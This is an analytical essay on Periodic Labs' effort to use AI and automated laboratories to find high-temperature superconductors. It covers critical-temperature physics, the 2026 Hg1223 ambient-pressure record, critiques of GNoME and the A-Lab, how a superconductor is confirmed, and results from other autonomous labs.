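
Superconductors and magnets make a good first test because they share much of the same laboratory work. Chemists can make both from powders and identify their phases by diffraction, so a model that reads diffraction patterns well should be useful for either. Neon's results on chemical systems outside its training set support this, at least for reading patterns.

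A superconductor's critical temperature depends mainly on its crystal structure. A permanent magnet must also resist demagnetisation, which depends heavily on the size of its grains and the material between them. Two samples of neodymium iron boron, the compound in the strongest common magnets, can have the same crystal structure but very different resistance to demagnetisation. A model trained only on superconductors might therefore identify the right compound but be unable to predict how to make a good magnet from it.

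Work for industrial customers may take Periodic even further from its first field. 网易 reports that Periodic is helping an unnamed semiconductor manufacturer with heat in chips and training a custom agent on that problem. If every customer needs a custom agent, general scientific skill is not transferring far. A direct test would be to train one of two identical models on the superconductor data, then train both on the same small set of magnet experiments. The difference between their scores on new magnets would measure how much the superconductor data helped.

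### Are experiments or intelligence in shorter supply?

Fedus argues that a superintelligent system without experiments could only go on thinking, and he considers a laboratory non-negotiable. Cubuk also stresses experiments. He told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, that he wanted his own company because they are so important in solid-state physics. Fedus's position seems at odds with his own report that Periodic's laboratory, while still small, was soon producing more data than its staff could understand.

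Both claims can be true, because the first is about having no experiments at all and the second is about which extra resource would help most once a laboratory is running. The imaginary furnaces show how quickly the scarcest resource can change. If an expert took three hours to interpret each of their 200 daily samples, the laboratory would need 75 people working eight-hour days, more than twice Periodic's staff at launch. Neon would do the same work for a little over $800 a day, but it would get nearly half the answers wrong on samples as hard as those in FrontierXRD.

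In his essay, Amodei similarly asks how much additional intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. His example of missing data is particle physics, where very able theorists have too few results from accelerators to choose between their theories. He also expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by designing experiments that reveal more.

Materials science probably lies between particle physics and software. Its experiments take hours or days, and one good idea can save hundreds of them. A better general model could therefore relieve Periodic's data overload as well as a specialised one could, so the overload is weak evidence for owning a laboratory. The argument for ownership is stronger where a model needs many rounds of experiments with unusual conditions and complete records. An outside laboratory could sell that service too, but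 it would have to report every failure in detail and let the customer keep changing the procedure.

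## Can an automated laboratory find and confirm a new superconductor?

Cubuk has proposed measuring Periodic's progress by the highest critical temperature of any superconductor the company has made. In the launch interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, he said the record for any material at ordinary pressure was about 135 kelvin (−138 °C). TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025), a summary of another interview from the same week, gives the founders' target as 200 kelvin. The launch statement, which Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes, lists superconductors as only one of the company's goals.

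As the founders argue, the search could produce useful results before it finds a superconductor, through the automated synthesis, measurement and simulation it requires. Maini reports that the company already has revenue from semiconductor firms. These by-products could make Periodic a good business even if it never finds a superconductor, but they are not evidence that it will.

An ordinary metal resists current because its electrons scatter off impurities and vibrating atoms. In a superconductor below its critical temperature, the electrons form pairs that share a single quantum state. Scattering an electron requires breaking a pair, and at low temperatures there is too little energy to do that, so the current flows without loss. In many superconductors, crystal vibrations hold the pairs together. An electron pulls nearby positive ions slightly closer, and the extra positive charge attracts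 a second electron.

A superconductor's critical temperature determines how much cooling it needs. *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026) recounts how Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury in 1911. Mercury superconducts only within a few degrees of absolute zero. Since 1987 physicists have had copper oxides that superconduct in liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin. In a room at 300 kelvin, removing one joule of heat from something at temperature T takes at least (300 − T)/T joules of work. That minimum is 70 joules at 4.2 kelvin, 2.9 at 77 kelvin and 0.5 at 200 kelvin, and real refrigerators need several times more.

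Switching to liquid nitrogen brought the biggest saving in cooling. A 200-kelvin superconductor would save less, but it could carry larger currents at 77 kelvin because that is so far below its critical temperature. Cubuk wants one mainly for scientific reasons. He thinks seeing such quantum effects at 200 kelvin would change how people view the universe, even before anyone made a product from it.

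### The record moved in 2026

Cubuk's figure is out of date. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised the record at ordinary pressure to 151 kelvin (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). They used Hg1223, an oxide of mercury, barium, calcium and copper that had held the previous record, 133 kelvin by their count, since 1993.

Physicists already knew that squeezing Hg1223 raises its critical temperature to as much as 164 kelvin. The team squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across between two diamonds, cooled them to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly released the pressure. In the best run, the critical temperature was 158 kelvin at nearly 190,000 times atmospheric pressure and 151 kelvin after the release. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, compares the result to diamond, which forms under pressure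 and remains diamond when the pressure is removed.

The improvement is fragile. One sample largely kept it for three days at 77 kelvin, but another sample's transition temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvin after it was warmed to room temperature. Lanthanum decahydride superconducts at up to 260 kelvin, but only at 190 gigapascals, about ten times the pressure in the best Hg1223 run.

The new record doesn't fit Periodic's plan very well. Cubuk chose superconductors partly because he expects the critical temperature to depend more on the crystal than on its defects. X-ray diffraction showed that Hg1223 had the same crystal structure before and after the treatment, though one peak was broader afterward. Deng and colleagues attribute the retained increase in critical temperature to strain and defects. A laboratory that only mixed and heated powders would have made ordinary Hg1223 and measured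 133 kelvin.

### What a calculation can predict

If theory could predict critical temperatures reliably, a laboratory would only have to make the best few candidates. Where vibrations pair the electrons, physicists can estimate the critical temperature with a formula that William McMillan published in 1968 and Philip Allen and Robert Dynes later revised:

Tc = (ω/1.2) exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))]

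ω is an average frequency of the crystal's vibrations, expressed as a temperature. λ, which stood for wavelength in Bragg's law, is now the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations. μ is the effective repulsion between electrons, which works against pairing. With ω = 300 kelvin, λ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the fraction is 2.08/0.838 = 2.48, and Tc is 250 × exp(−2.48), or about 21 kelvin.

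Small errors in these inputs change the predicted Tc by several kelvin. If λ is 0.8, Tc falls to 14 kelvin, and if it is 1.2, Tc rises to 27. Physicists can calculate ω and λ with density functional theory, but they usually just assume a value of μ between 0.10 and 0.15, and raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers Tc from 21 kelvin to 16. The formula is good enough to separate a 5-kelvin candidate from a 30-kelvin one, but it can't reliably rank two candidates a few degrees apart. It also doesn't predict whether anyone can make the compound.

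For the formula to give a Tc of 200 kelvin with λ = 2 and μ = 0.1, ω must be about 1,400 kelvin, though the formula tends to underestimate Tc when the coupling is that strong. Light atoms vibrate fastest, so physicists look for high critical temperatures in compounds rich in hydrogen, such as lanthanum decahydride. It is difficult to find one that survives at ordinary pressure.

The formula does not cover the copper oxides, because it assumes that vibrations supply the attraction between electrons and that repulsion is a modest correction. In copper oxides the electrons repel one another so strongly that the parent compounds are insulators, although standard density functional calculations predict metals. Physicists still disagree about what pairs the electrons. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) describes new evidence suggesting that the pseudogap,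 a partial loss of available electron states in these materials, may compete with superconductivity rather than foster it.

Nobody can calculate the answer for the copper oxides, the family that holds the record, which strengthens Periodic's case for experiments. It also makes the planned loop less effective, because the simulations that are meant to discard bad candidates with little effort are least useful for this family.

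### The chemists' objections

In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of supposedly stable crystals and reported little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They did accept that the method produced believable compositions.

The GNoME paper reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That supports the stability predictions, but it doesn't show that the compounds are useful. A low energy does not make a compound a superconductor, and the GNoME project left making and measuring the compounds to others.

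In 2023 the developers of the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Berkeley, reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the reported products in 2024 and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the automated analysis of X-ray diffraction patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had ignored disorder, in which different elements share the same sites in a crystal at random. They estimated that two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known disordered compounds.

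If two metals share one kind of crystal site equally, arranging them at random adds an entropy of k ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 900 °C this lowers the free energy by 0.070 eV per site, or 0.018 eV per atom if a quarter of the atoms are on such sites. The disordered crystal is then more stable at that temperature than an ordered one whose calculated energy is only 0.01 eV per atom lower.

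Diffraction may not distinguish the ordered structure from a disordered one. Ordering often adds only a few weak peaks, which can disappear in the noise if the two metals scatter X-rays about equally. Software that compares the pattern only with the ordered structure may then report that the laboratory has made its target.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, acknowledged that people could analyse the patterns better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that *Nature* later corrected the paper, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

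The critics have a much stronger case about novelty. A model rewarded for the A-Lab's reported successes would have learned to remake known compounds, and Periodic Neon is not yet accurate enough to rule out mistaking known compounds for new ones.

The objection is weaker for superconductors than for materials in general, because a new superconductor doesn't have to be a new compound. Chemists had known magnesium diboride for about half a century before a Japanese group found in 2001 that it superconducts at 39 kelvin. An automated laboratory that mistook a known disordered compound for a new one could still discover a superconductor by cooling the compound and measuring it properly.

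### What counts as confirmation

Physicists first check that the resistance falls to zero. They pass a current through two wires and measure the voltage with two others, which keeps the resistance of the contacts out of the result. The voltage should fall below what the instrument can detect. A steep drop in resistance is not enough, because other changes in a material can cause one.

Because a minor phase could carry all the current, physicists also use a magnetic test. A superconductor cooled in a weak magnetic field pushes the field out of its interior (the Meissner effect). The strength of this magnetic response indicates how much of the sample is superconducting. Physicists must also identify the phase responsible, and another laboratory should be able to reproduce the result by following the recipe.

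The 151-kelvin record shows how much care is needed to confirm a superconductor. At 151 kelvin, the resistance starts to fall steeply on cooling, but it reaches zero only at a lower temperature. When Deng and colleagues increased the current, the whole transition moved to lower temperatures, as it should in a superconductor. A magnetic test on one sample then indicated that about 78 per cent of its volume was superconducting, but by then the sample had warmed up and its critical temperature was only about 140 kelvin. The magnetic evidence therefore supports the claim of a record, but does not directly support the figure of 151 kelvin.

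Another sample showed a sudden change at 172 kelvin while warming. The team could not reproduce it and did not claim it as the record. An automated system rewarded for the highest measured critical temperature would have given that sample the top score, unless the reward also required the result to be repeated.

The best-known false alarm is LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that it superconducted at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. They reported a sharp drop in resistance near 105 °C and showed a flake partly floating above a magnet. Within weeks, other researchers had traced the drop to copper sulphide, an impurity from the synthesis that changes structure at about that temperature. Purer crystals of LK-99 were insulators, and ordinary magnetism could explain the floating.

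Cubuk says Periodic's instruments would have caught the error quickly because they can measure properties directly across a range of temperatures, according to TBPN Digest. That is plausible, but a temperature sweep alone would not have revealed the error. The Korean team had measured resistance at different temperatures, and the drop in resistance was part of what misled them. A laboratory would also have had to identify the copper sulphide, run a proper magnetic test or make purer samples. Automation would help most with purer samples, by making a series with less and less sulphide to see whether the drop shrank. Periodic has not published such a test, and ordinary laboratories settled the question in weeks.

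False alarms will be a bigger problem for a laboratory that makes many samples. If one in 10,000 of the 73,000 samples the imaginary furnaces produce each year were a record-breaking superconductor, which is a generous assumption, there would be about seven real discoveries. A first test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other samples would also produce about 730 false alarms. A second test with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about seven, and a third would remove nearly all of those. But this works only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons, and a badly calibrated thermometer could spoil all three.

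### Results from other autonomous laboratories

Language models can now run a narrow series of real materials experiments. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio et al., 2026) describes SynAgent, a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to run an automated laboratory. SynAgent grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, to find the temperature that gave the best-ordered crystals. It alternated between temperatures it predicted would succeed and temperatures it predicted would fail, and recorded its prediction each time.

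In 18 experiments, 15 of SynAgent's predictions were correct and three were wrong. It first predicted that 600 °C would work well, but the film was almost completely disordered. It then predicted that 700 °C would fail, but the film was good. Later it predicted that 650 °C would fail, but that film was the best up to that point. These results led it to a window between 650 and 690 °C, with the best film at 670 °C. Two of its three most informative experiments were ones it had predicted would fail, so a system that tried only the recipes it rated highest might have taken longer to find the window.

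SynAgent's task was much easier than finding a superconductor. The material was well known, people had specified which diffraction peaks to compare, and temperature was the only setting to change. Eighteen evenly spaced temperatures between 250 and 750 °C would have been about 29 degrees apart, so at least one would have fallen in the 40-degree window. Unlike an evenly spaced search, SynAgent could concentrate later experiments in that window and explain in writing what it had learned.

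An autonomous laboratory at North Carolina State University searched a much larger space of billions of possible recipes for tiny light-emitting crystals and found brighter ones within half a day, according to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*. Brightness is quick to measure, like the fluorescence in the Ginkgo experiments. A superconductor gives no such signal at room temperature, so a laboratory has to cool every sample to test whether the recipe worked.

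There is also evidence that machine learning can help find superconductors. In *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more*, Aalto University reports that physicists used it to discover two. Finding a new superconductor is much easier than finding one that works above 151 kelvin, since most known superconductors work only at very low temperatures.

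Autonomous laboratories still depend heavily on people. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container can stop it. A graduate student then gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and tries to fix the problem remotely using the laboratory's cameras. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

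Changing the experiment takes even more work. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that existing autonomous laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for, and that specialists have to engineer each new one. Their system does some of that engineering by modelling the room from photographs, practising in simulation and then refining the robots' movements on real equipment. In one test, after a person had supplied the starting information and approved the plan, the system prepared 96 small samples of light-emitting particles, sealed the plate holding them and loaded it into an instrument.

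A superconductor search would need this kind of flexibility. A robot that loads furnaces may not be able to attach four fine wires to a brittle pellet, and releasing pressure suddenly inside a diamond cell would require a different set-up. Magnetic tests need no wires, so Periodic could use them to screen powders and leave the delicate resistance measurements to its staff.

### What Periodic has announced

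As of early December 2026, no public report credits Periodic with discovering a new material or superconductor. 机器之心's October account of the company describes Neon and the large volume of laboratory data, but no discovery. In June, Maini attributed the rise in the company's reported valuation to early commercial traction "rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough".

Periodic's silence is weak evidence that the approach has failed. The company is less than two years old and has said it will publish selectively, so it may have unannounced results. It also has advisers who could judge a claim well, including Zhi-Xun Shen, who studies superconductors experimentally, the theorist Steven Kivelson and the synthesis expert Mercouri Kanatzidis. By Cubuk's own measure, though, Periodic would now have to exceed a critical temperature of 151 kelvin, and it has not publicly reported a critical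 temperature for anything it has made.
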